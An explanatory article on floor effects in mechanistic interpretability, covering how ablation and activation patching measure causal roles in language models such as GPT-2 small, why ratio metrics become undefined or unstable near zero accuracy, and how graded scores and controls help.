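# Floor effects in interpretability experiments: causal analysis when a model fails the task

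## How interpretability experiments measure cause, and what a floor effect is

A floor effect is a measurement failure that occurs when scores bunch at the bottom of a scale, which cannot record differences or declines below its lowest possible score. The term comes from statistics and psychological testing, but the same problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In a common experiment, researchers switch off one part of a language model and measure how much worse the model becomes at a task. If performance collapses, they conclude that the part helped to cause the behaviour. This method works only if the intact model performs well enough for its score to fall. If the model already fails the task, removing an important part can give the same score as removing a useless one.

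### From a prompt to a prediction

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in between. The model first converts each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum, one for each token position, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

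Attention layers and MLP blocks alternate in the stack. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of a later token. For example, a head can make a name near the beginning of a sentence available at the end. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards but still popular for this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

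Every head and MLP block adds its output to the same sum. A researcher can therefore delete or swap one component's output and let the rest of the model run as usual.

### The indirect object sentence

The standard example is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave an apple to", which an English speaker would continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such sentences to build a task called indirect object identification, filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The correct answer is the name that appears only once.

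Researchers can score the model's answer in several ways, and the choice matters a lot. *Accuracy* is the share of prompts answered correctly, and *clean accuracy* is the unmodified model's accuracy on ordinary prompts. The *log-probability* of the right answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John".

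*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, includes numbers for one such prompt. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%. The log-probability of "Mary" is about −0.36, and the logit difference is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John". The second most probable word is "the", slightly ahead of "John".

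Because of that runner-up, clean accuracy depends on what counts as correct. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names. The right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, which would fit a stricter scoring where the right name has to beat every other token.

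Accuracy also scores each prompt only as right or wrong. Many components usually contribute to an answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that an important one can seem to have no effect because removing it doesn't change the score on any prompt. The whole effect can also be attributed to whichever component happens to change the score. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but note that it can also increase just because the wrong answer's logit falls.

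### Removing a head

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. To ablate a head, the researcher runs the model on the ordinary prompt and overwrites the head's output before it joins the residual stream. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant. They preferred mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps the information these sentences share, that a name belongs here, but not which name it is. Another option is to use the head's output from a different prompt.

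The TransformerLens tutorial zero-ablates head 9 in layer 9, a "name mover" that attends to the right name and copies it to the output. On eight prompts, the intact model has an average logit difference of 3.55, of which this head directly supplies 2.99. After the ablation, the average difference is still 2.92, although simple subtraction predicts about 0.57.

Other heads compensated for most of the loss. One head that normally lowers the correct name's logit lowered it less, and a "backup" name mover in a later layer took over part of the copying. Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect on a larger scale when they knocked out all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

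So a small effect can mislead even on a task the model does well. Here it misleads because the model is redundant. The measure itself is fine, since the logit difference had plenty of room to fall and fell by an average of 0.63. Accuracy might well not have changed, because the weakest of the eight prompts started with a logit difference of 1.72, and a loss of about 0.63 on each prompt would have left the right name ahead of the wrong one every time.

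### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it as three runs of the model, which go as follows for the example sentence.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave an apple to", and the researcher saves its activations, the numbers that each component outputs. The right answer is "Mary".
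2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the same sentence with one name changed: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave an apple to". Now "John" is the right continuation.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and checks how far the output swings back towards "Mary".

In the TransformerLens version, the clean prompts score +3.55 and the corrupted ones −3.55, because each corrupted prompt mirrors a clean one. The tutorial rescales the patched score so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second mention of a name restores nearly all of the clean behaviour. In the late layers, the patch must be applied at the final word instead. So around layers 7 and 8, heads move information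 identifying the repeated name from its second mention to the final word.

Both sentences have the same two people, shop and apple, so the patch identifies components that track the repeated name, but not those that detect that some name should come next. Ablation is less specific because it disrupts everything the head was doing, including functions unrelated to the question.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests *sufficiency*, or whether the component's clean output is enough to produce the behaviour. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") tests *necessity*, or whether the behaviour breaks without that clean output. Ablation, like noising, tests necessity.

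Restoring a component and corrupting it can lead to different conclusions about its role. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces the output. The backup name movers are close to this second case.

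Researchers use such tests to find a *circuit*, a small set of components and their connections that is said to produce the behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect object task has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name. Name mover heads copy the remaining name, and other heads steer them away from the repeated one. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other attention heads were mean-ablated. A more recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), requires several results together before calling the evidence for a circuit strong. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it. The effect should also carry over to examples not used to find the circuit.

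*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow for these experiments, which begins with observing a behaviour that the network displays. If the model fails the clean prompt, there is no correct performance for an ablation to disrupt, and the clean run may contain no right answer for a patch to transfer.

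### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. If preschool children take an IQ test designed for adults, nearly all of them will score at or near the minimum, even though they differ in ability. Statisticians call such data censored, because all we can infer from a score at the floor is that the true level is at or below the floor.

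Floor effects can be very large. Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) report in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* that most intelligence tests do not go below an IQ of 40. They cite an earlier sample of 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, in which 94% of the boys got the lowest possible score in arithmetic. Their remedy was to use the raw scores, which contain information that the conversion to official scores discards. In their worked example, a ten-year-old has a raw score of 10 on a subtest where the average for that age is 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37. That child is 4.25 standard deviations below the mean, but the official scale stops at three.

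A floor can also hide the effect of an intervention, which makes the parallel with ablation closer. Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, examined vocabulary tests of Hispanic preschool children from poor families. So many scores were near the bottom that it was hard to distinguish the children who had received the intervention from the control group.

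A ceiling effect is the same thing at the top of the scale. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of the indirect object prompts, so an intervention could raise that score by at most 0.7 percentage points. The average probability of the right name is 49%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

*Headroom* is how far a score can still move in the direction the researcher expects the intervention to push it. For ablation, that direction is usually down. The floor for accuracy is zero when the model may answer with any token. In a multiple-choice task, the floor is normally the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model with 90% clean accuracy has 90 percentage points of headroom on free answers and 65 on four-option questions. A model that scores 27% on those four-option questions has only two points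 of headroom, and sampling noise can easily hide an effect that small.

Suppose a researcher ablates one head in a model that answers 90% of a task's prompts correctly, and accuracy drops to 40%. The model needed something from that head on at least half of the prompts, though the head may not do anything specific to this task, since an ablation can also cause general damage. The researcher then does the same to a model that scores 0%, and it still scores 0%.

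The fall from 90% to 40% is evidence that the first head matters, but the unchanged 0% does not show that the second head is irrelevant, because accuracy cannot fall below 0%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) makes this point for GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task where the model gets nothing right. The second head may do nothing for the task. But ablating it may also have cut the probability of the right answer on a typical prompt from 3% to 0.1%, a fall in log-probability from −3.5 to −6.9. Accuracy would not change if a wrong word was already well ahead. Or the head may do its own share of the work properly, and a later component spoils the result.

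## What becomes undefined when the baseline is near zero

To compare tasks or models with different baselines, many studies report a ratio instead of the raw drop in accuracy. An unchanged accuracy of 0% is uninformative, but near the floor a ratio may not exist. A measure is *undefined* when its denominator is zero, and *unstable* when the denominator is so small that one or two answers can change the result substantially. It is *censored* when the recorded drop is smaller than the real damage because accuracy cannot fall below 0%.

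### What each measure divides by

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy after the ablation. It has no denominator, so it is always defined, but it can't exceed clean accuracy. When clean accuracy is 0%, the drop is zero, or negative if the ablation produces a right answer.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so they ablated each circuit and then, separately, a random set of other components with the same size and the same mix of types. Their necessity score compares the two:

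necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / clean accuracy

Faithfulness approaches the circuit from the other side, by keeping it and ablating the rest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance score, in their case a logit difference. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

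For activation patching, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference (LD) in a similar way:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

| Measure | Denominator | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | none | never, but it can't exceed clean accuracy |
| Necessity score | clean accuracy | the intact model gets nothing right |
| Faithfulness | full model minus empty model | the full model scores the same as one with every component ablated |
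| Patching effect | clean run minus corrupted run | the logit difference is the same on both prompts |

### Zero accuracy is not a zero gap

Only the necessity score has accuracy in its denominator. The other two ratios depend on a gap between logit differences, and that gap can be large even if the model gets every answer wrong, or zero even if it gets many right.

On the sentence about Mary and John, a model whose top prediction is always "the" might still rank "Mary" three logits above "John" on the clean prompt and "John" three logits above "Mary" on the corrupted prompt. Its accuracy is 0% if any token counts as an answer, but the gap between the runs is six logits, so patching works normally. Another model might prefer "Mary" by three logits whichever name the sentence repeats. It gets every clean prompt of this kind right, but the gap between its runs is zero, so the patching effect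 is undefined. Its preference for "Mary" happens to match the answer, and there is no information about the repeated name for a patch to carry over.

A benchmark score of zero doesn't determine whether these ratios are defined. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small got 0% on two-number addition when it always output its most probable token. Its logit differences might still separate one sum from another, but a researcher would have to measure them to find out. Zhang and Nanda patched the larger GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts where its accuracy was only 49%. The patching effect was still defined because the logit difference can change between prompts even when the right answer isn't the model's top prediction.

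A small gap between the full and empty models can still make faithfulness misleading, because faithfulness divides by that gap. If the full model's logit difference is 0.1 and the empty model's is 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.3 has a faithfulness of 3, and one with −0.2 has a faithfulness of −2. A difference of 0.5 between the circuits becomes a difference of 5 in faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues summarise a method by its faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, but this doesn't remove the problem, because all ten values share one denominator.

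The gap can also be negative. Suppose a model prefers the wrong answer by 2 logits, the empty model has no preference, and the circuit prefers the wrong answer by 1.6 logits. Faithfulness is 0.8, the same as if both preferences were for the right answer. The circuit explains the model's behaviour well, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone that this behaviour is an error.

Skipping normalisation avoids the denominator. Zhang and Nanda also measured patching by the unnormalised rise in the correct answer's probability, which is always defined. But a probability can't go below zero, and corruption may already have brought the correct answer's probability close to zero. A component that lowers it further then has almost no measurable effect. Zhang and Nanda did find that probability can miss components that hurt performance. This floor is in the corrupted run, so it affects even models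 that do the task well.

A third score, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. By this score, patching succeeds when it brings the model's whole output distribution closer to that of the clean run. The score can still be computed when the model fails the task, but it then measures how well patching restores the model's usual wrong answer.

### Two hundred questions

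Li and Subramani evaluated each ablation on 200 held-out questions, a number that makes the necessity score easy to calculate. The three cases below are invented.

| Clean | Random set removed | Circuit removed | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 right (80%) | 140 right (70%) | 40 right (20%) | (140 − 40) / 160 = 0.625 |
| 4 right (2%) | 4 right (2%) | 0 right (0%) | (4 − 0) / 4 = 1.0 |
| 0 right (0%) | 0 right (0%) | 0 right (0%) | 0 / 0 |

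The middle row has the highest score but by far the weakest evidence. One more or one fewer right answer after the circuit's removal would change the score by about 0.006 in the top row and by 0.25 in the middle row. Suppose the circuit were no more important than the random set, and each of the four answers was lost to just one of the two ablations, with equal probability. Ablating the circuit would still lose all four answers, and ablating the random set none, one time in sixteen. A researcher who tests dozens of circuits on a task like this should expect several perfect scores by luck.

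The score can exceed 1. For one task, Li and Subramani report a necessity of 1.03 for a circuit of individual neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy can't go below zero, so this can only happen if the model did slightly better with the random set removed than intact. If the baseline were only a few correct answers, the same small improvement would be much larger relative to the baseline. If the baseline were zero, one lucky answer after the random ablation would give a score of 1/0, which is undefined.

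On tasks with few possible answers, the score can instead be insensitive to ablation because the model is guessing. Gemma 2 2B got 51% on true-or-false logic problems, and Li and Subramani found a necessity close to zero, as they expected. A model that guesses both before and after the ablation scores about 50% each time. Subtracting chance from the denominator is a natural correction, but it leaves a denominator of one percentage point, or two questions out of 200, which makes the score unstable.

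An ablated model may also score well below 50% on such tasks. Li and Subramani count the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the answer, and a badly damaged model may output neither "true" nor "false". The necessity score would then be high even for a model that never solved the logic problems, because the ablation destroyed its ability to give an answer of the right form.

### What zero out of 200 can rule out

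A score of 0 in 200 doesn't prove that the model's true accuracy is zero. Let p be its accuracy over all the prompts that the task could generate. If the 200 prompts are independent draws from these, the chance of getting every one wrong is (1 − p)^200. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is down to 5%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

True accuracy could therefore be as high as 1.5%. The approximation 3/n gives the same figure for n = 200 and 0.15% for n = 2,000. Prompts built from a few shared templates are not fully independent, so the bound is too low for them.

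The bound limits the possible accuracy drop to 1.5 points, but it doesn't limit the necessity score. If true accuracy is 1%, the circuit might be responsible for all of it or none of it, and either way a sample of 200 prompts will often contain no right answers in any condition. A sample of 10,000 would help, because it would contain about 100 right answers that an ablation could remove. If true accuracy is exactly zero, a larger sample wouldn't help.

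### Necessity needs a success to explain

The 0/0 is more than an arithmetical accident. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did in fact occur. A court asks this kind of question when it has to decide whether a chemical caused a particular patient's disease. For an ablation, the cause is the working head and the outcome is the right answer:

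PN = P(wrong without the head, given that the head was intact and the answer was right)

If the model never answers correctly, the probability of necessity (PN) is undefined because it is conditioned on a correct answer, which has probability zero.

Tian and Pearl show that PN equals the relative fall, (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / intact accuracy, if nothing confounds cause and outcome and the effect is monotonic. Ablation satisfies the first assumption because the researcher decides when to remove the head. Monotonicity here means that removing the head never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Language models can easily violate this, since some heads make the right answer less likely, and the relative fall is then only a lower bound on PN. The necessity score has the same form as the relative fall, except that its numerator uses accuracy under random ablation in place of intact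 accuracy.

Epidemiologists can't observe the same patient both exposed and unexposed, but researchers with a model's weights can run the same prompt with and without the head. PN is then the share of originally right answers that the ablation makes wrong. Suppose the intact model gets 160 of 200 questions right, and the ablation makes 120 of these wrong but corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers. PN is 120/160, or 0.75. The relative fall in accuracy is lower, at 0.69, because the 10 corrected answers offset part of the loss, leaving 50 right.

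The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) starts from the opposite situation. Given that the cause was absent and the outcome did not occur, it is the probability that supplying the cause would have produced the outcome. Under the same assumptions,

PS = (accuracy with the cause − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator of the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the failure rate without the cause, which is largest when the model always fails. If an intervention raised accuracy from 0% to 30%, its PS would be 0.3. This is why experiments that try to rescue a failing model can produce a usable number where ablation can't. PS becomes undefined at the ceiling, when the model never fails without the cause.

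When a model has 0% accuracy, PS is zero for a head already present in it. This shows only that the head isn't enough for a right answer in that model.

Under Tian and Pearl's assumptions, the plain accuracy drop is the probability that the head is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the model answers correctly with the head and incorrectly without it. If the model always fails, this probability is zero for every head.

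### Small denominators in models that succeed

Ratios can become unstable long before the whole task reaches the floor. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect object circuit. Unlike the faithfulness formula above, the ratio behind that figure does not include an empty model. Wang and colleagues averaged each logit difference over all prompts before dividing. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt before averaging, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

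A circuit's logit difference is very unlikely to be hundreds of times larger than normal, so the full model's must have been close to zero on those prompts. One such prompt can greatly change the average ratio. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3.2, 3.2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 7.4/8.01, or 92%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 80%, 80% and 10,000%, which average to nearly 3,400%.

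Averaging first is the better choice for a model that usually succeeds, but it helps less when the model is at chance. If the full model prefers the right answer by four logits on half of the prompts and the wrong one by four logits on the other half, the average is zero and the ratio is undefined, even though the model has a strong preference on every prompt. Averaging can also hide poor explanations. Miller and colleagues object that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, where the errors go in both directions.

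Epidemiologists have the same problem with the *proportion mediated*, the share of a total effect that passes through an intermediate variable. For example, they might estimate how much of education's effect on blood pressure passes through body mass index. Activation patching is a form of mediation analysis. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the total effect, the part that a patch recovers is the effect through one component, and the normalised patching effect is the proportion mediated.

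In *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) simulated data with no true total effect and got implausible proportions mediated. They advise researchers in this position to consider whether a mediation analysis is appropriate. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found 21 papers that reported a proportion mediated from fewer than 500 participants. Earlier simulations had shown the proportion to be unstable in samples that small. According to the review, the proportion can also be large when the underlying effects are too small to matter, as with the four answers in the middle row above.

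The total effect can be zero because a direct and an indirect effect cancel out, as Carter and colleagues point out. In a language model, one head might raise the logit difference by two while another lowers it by two. The total is then zero and every proportion is undefined, but removing either head still produces an easily measured change of two. *LiMA*, a paper on mediation between molecular traits, recommends considering the direct and indirect effects separately. The equivalent for patching is to report the change in logits and the size of the gap alongside the ratio, or instead of it. Carter and colleagues also warn that indirect effects found without a total effect are prone to being false positives, which is a particular concern when a model has hundreds of heads to test.

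### How a low baseline imitates specificity

Researchers often want to show that a component serves one task and not others. The usual evidence is that ablating it lowers accuracy on that task and hardly changes it on the others. If accuracy on the other tasks was already near the floor, a component whose ablation impairs the model generally will also pass this test.

Suppose an ablation does exactly the same damage to every task, dividing the odds of a right answer by 9.3. (At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1.)

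| Clean accuracy | After the ablation | Drop in points | Drop as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | 14 | 14% |
| 80% | 30% | 50 | 63% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 40 | 81% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2 | 89% |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

The damage was uniform by construction, but only when measured in odds. Comparing the second and fourth rows in percentage points would wrongly suggest that the component matters for one task and not for the other, while using shares of clean accuracy would wrongly suggest that the weak task was damaged more. Another researcher could defend a different scale on which the damage to these tasks was unequal.

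Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imagined memory experiment in which recall fell faster in one condition than in another. Whether people really forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of recalling it, which nobody knows. Of the four possible curves Loftus drew for this relationship, two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it. If we know only that better memories are recalled more often, the only safe evidence of such a difference is a crossover, in which the order of the conditions changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) describes floor and ceiling effects in such data as "merely a manifestation of the deeper underlying problem" of scale.

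A survey of experiments on the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession, shows the mistake in real data. Researchers disagreed about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. According to *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, accuracy curves converged near the 100% limit in every experiment that found this effect and in none of the others. The limit had squeezed the conditions together at one end of the curve, which looked like an interaction, and a floor can produce the same misleading pattern.

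Rescaling can stretch small differences near a floor, but it can't separate scores that are all exactly zero. In the twin study *Are Genetic and Environmental Risk Factors for Psychopathology Amplified in Children*, many children had no symptoms on the checklist. No transformation could remove that floor, so the researchers fitted a statistical model for censored data.

For circuits, a crossover would mean that removing circuit A hurts task A more than removing circuit B does, and the order is reversed on task B. This holds on any scale that preserves the order of scores, but the model's scores on both tasks must have room to fall. If the model already gets 0% on task B, both ablations leave it there, so neither can hurt task B more than the other.

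Li and Subramani's own test of specificity takes a similar approach. They measure how far accuracy on a task falls when they remove that task's circuit, then subtract the average fall on the same task when they remove each of the other five tasks' circuits. Both falls are measured from the same baseline, so a low baseline can't make a circuit look specific when it isn't, but it can hide real specificity by shrinking both falls towards zero.

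Their main result holds whether damage is measured in points or as a share of baseline accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of neurons damaged their own task much more than other circuits did, by 26 points or 29.7%. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.4 points or −0.2%.

Two of the six tasks showed no specificity in that model with either kind of circuit, but the two null results should be interpreted differently. On indirect objects, the model started at 100%, so accuracy had room to fall, yet removing the task's neuron circuit left it unchanged. This is evidence that the model can do the task without those neurons, either because they do nothing essential or because others take over. On the true-or-false problems, the model started at 51%, close to chance, so the absence of a difference there is almost no evidence about the circuit.

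## Experiments that replace accuracy with a graded score

At the floor, log-probability sometimes reveals damage that accuracy misses. Huang tested this with GPT-2 small on two tasks, one the model does almost perfectly and one it always fails.

### A task the model can do and a task it can't

In the first task, copying, the prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The second is addition, with prompts like "Q: 7+5=" and numbers from 1 to 20. Huang generated 200 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was the model's top prediction.

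GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic. The mean log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 nats on arithmetic (a nat is a natural-log unit, and losing one divides a probability by about 2.7). The right answer therefore had a typical probability of about 44% on copying and 0.06% on arithmetic, which could still fall even though arithmetic accuracy was already zero.

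Huang reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for arithmetic accuracy. The interval has zero width because of the bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If all 200 results are zeros, every new sample is also all zeros. The binomial bound in the previous section still allows a true accuracy of up to 1.5%.

Huang then set each of the model's 144 heads to zero in turn and recorded how much the right word's log-probability fell on copying. Because some heads will look important by luck, Huang split the copying prompts in half, picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them again on the other. There, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the right word's probability by about a third.

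For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, had an average effect of 0.051 nats. No set in either group reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974.

Accuracy could easily have failed to show this effect even on the copying task, because a word whose probability falls from 44% to 29% may still be the most probable one.

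A graded score doesn't help if the ablation itself is wrong. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed part of many heads without fully removing any of them. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of the corrected ablation (0.057), and the two lists of top five heads did not overlap.

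### The same floor in activation patching

Zhang and Nanda had made the argument about metrics for activation patching three years earlier. They were looking for two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), that make the right name less likely in the indirect object task. They patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

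When the corrupted prompt repeated the other name, the correct name from the original prompt still had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. Patching head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed this threshold even though it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability. Zhang and Nanda did detect the head when they used logit difference.

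A stronger corruption, which replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, lowered the starting probability of the original correct name further, to 0.0005. Logit difference still revealed both harmful heads, but probability now revealed neither.

With a weaker corruption, the probability had more room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, and they detected both heads even when they used probability as the score. But they advise against this method because the noise gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training and seems to disrupt the mechanism under study. It is therefore safer to change the score than to choose a corruption because it keeps the probability off the floor.

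A continuous score can still have a floor, as probability does at zero. Log-probabilities and logit differences have no lower limit, and a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is a loss of about 1.3 nats in log-probability.

### What else can move a log-probability

The main objection to graded scores is that they can change even when the model has learned nothing about the task. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the right answer always has a log-probability, and almost any ablation will change it. A measurable effect is therefore not evidence that the model has a mechanism for the task.

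The arithmetic score shows how serious this is. The log-probability of a right sum is the sum of two parts:

log P(right sum) = log P(any possible sum) + log P(right sum, given that the answer is a possible sum)

The first part measures whether the model answers with a suitable number at all, and only the second concerns addition. Two numbers from 1 to 20 have 39 possible sums, so a program that guessed evenly among them would score −3.66 nats, much better than GPT-2 small's −7.44. A model that gave the 39 sums a combined probability of just 2.3%, divided evenly, would also score −7.44. If an ablation reduced that 2.3% to 1.75%, the score would fall by 0.27 nats, even though the model never did any arithmetic.

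Token frequency can have a similar effect. An ablation might shift probability from rare numbers to common ones, which would lower the score on prompts whose answers are rare.

The third alternative is general damage. Deleting a component changes the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They mean-ablated a block, which is the same as adding a vector to the residual stream. Then they added a vector with the same entries in shuffled order, which had the same size but no relation to what the block had computed.

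In one model, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount. The test can detect a difference when there is one, because in another model, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones.

The log-probabilities differed between real and shuffled damage by up to about 0.1 nats. But the right class kept almost the same rank among the 1,000 classes either way, so Kousar and Zia concluded that the ablations had changed the model's confidence but not its ordering of the classes. Some interventions raised the average probability of the right class while lowering accuracy. These classifiers were about 80% accurate, so the experiment doesn't test a floor effect. But if small changes in log-probability can be misleading when a model works, we should be at least as suspicious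 of them when it fails.

Comparisons between whole models have the same problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the correlation between training compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options, only 40% of questions passed that threshold.

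The wrong options had usually become more probable too. The probability of the right option alone doesn't always determine whether the model answers correctly. If that probability is 0.4, the model answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is divided evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly when one of them has it all.

### Controls, and what they establish

Comparing the right answer with plausible wrong ones removes the effect of format from the score. If a researcher subtracts the log-probability of "13" from that of "12", the contribution of format is the same for both and cancels out. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for the same reason. In their example, a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally would affect the probability of "Mary" but not the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". To control for token frequency, the researcher can choose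 prompts so that each number is the right answer as often as it is the wrong one.

But the contrast can reintroduce the floor effect. If GPT-2 small doesn't prefer right sums to nearby wrong ones, the average difference is zero before any ablation, so an ablation has no preference to remove. A graded score helps only when the model has partial knowledge that accuracy misses. Measuring the contrast in the intact model is an easy way to check for such knowledge, and it should come before any ablation. Huang's graded score uses only the right answer, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-2 small knew anything about addition.

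Held-out data guard against choosing heads by luck, and matched controls show whether a head's effect is larger than a typical head's. Neither shows what the head does, because a head that the model needs for nearly everything would pass both tests on nearly any task.

Huang's specificity test is the best available evidence on this point. It subtracts the selected heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. For GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random sets scored at least as high (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The selected heads still had a much larger effect on copying than the controls.

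Huang repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, a model with half as many layers, which also scored 0.0% on arithmetic and got 90.0% on copying. Its specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Subtracting specificity from the copying effect gives the approximate cost to arithmetic:

| Average fall in log-probability (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.41 | 0.59 |
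| Selected heads, arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Random heads, arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.06 |

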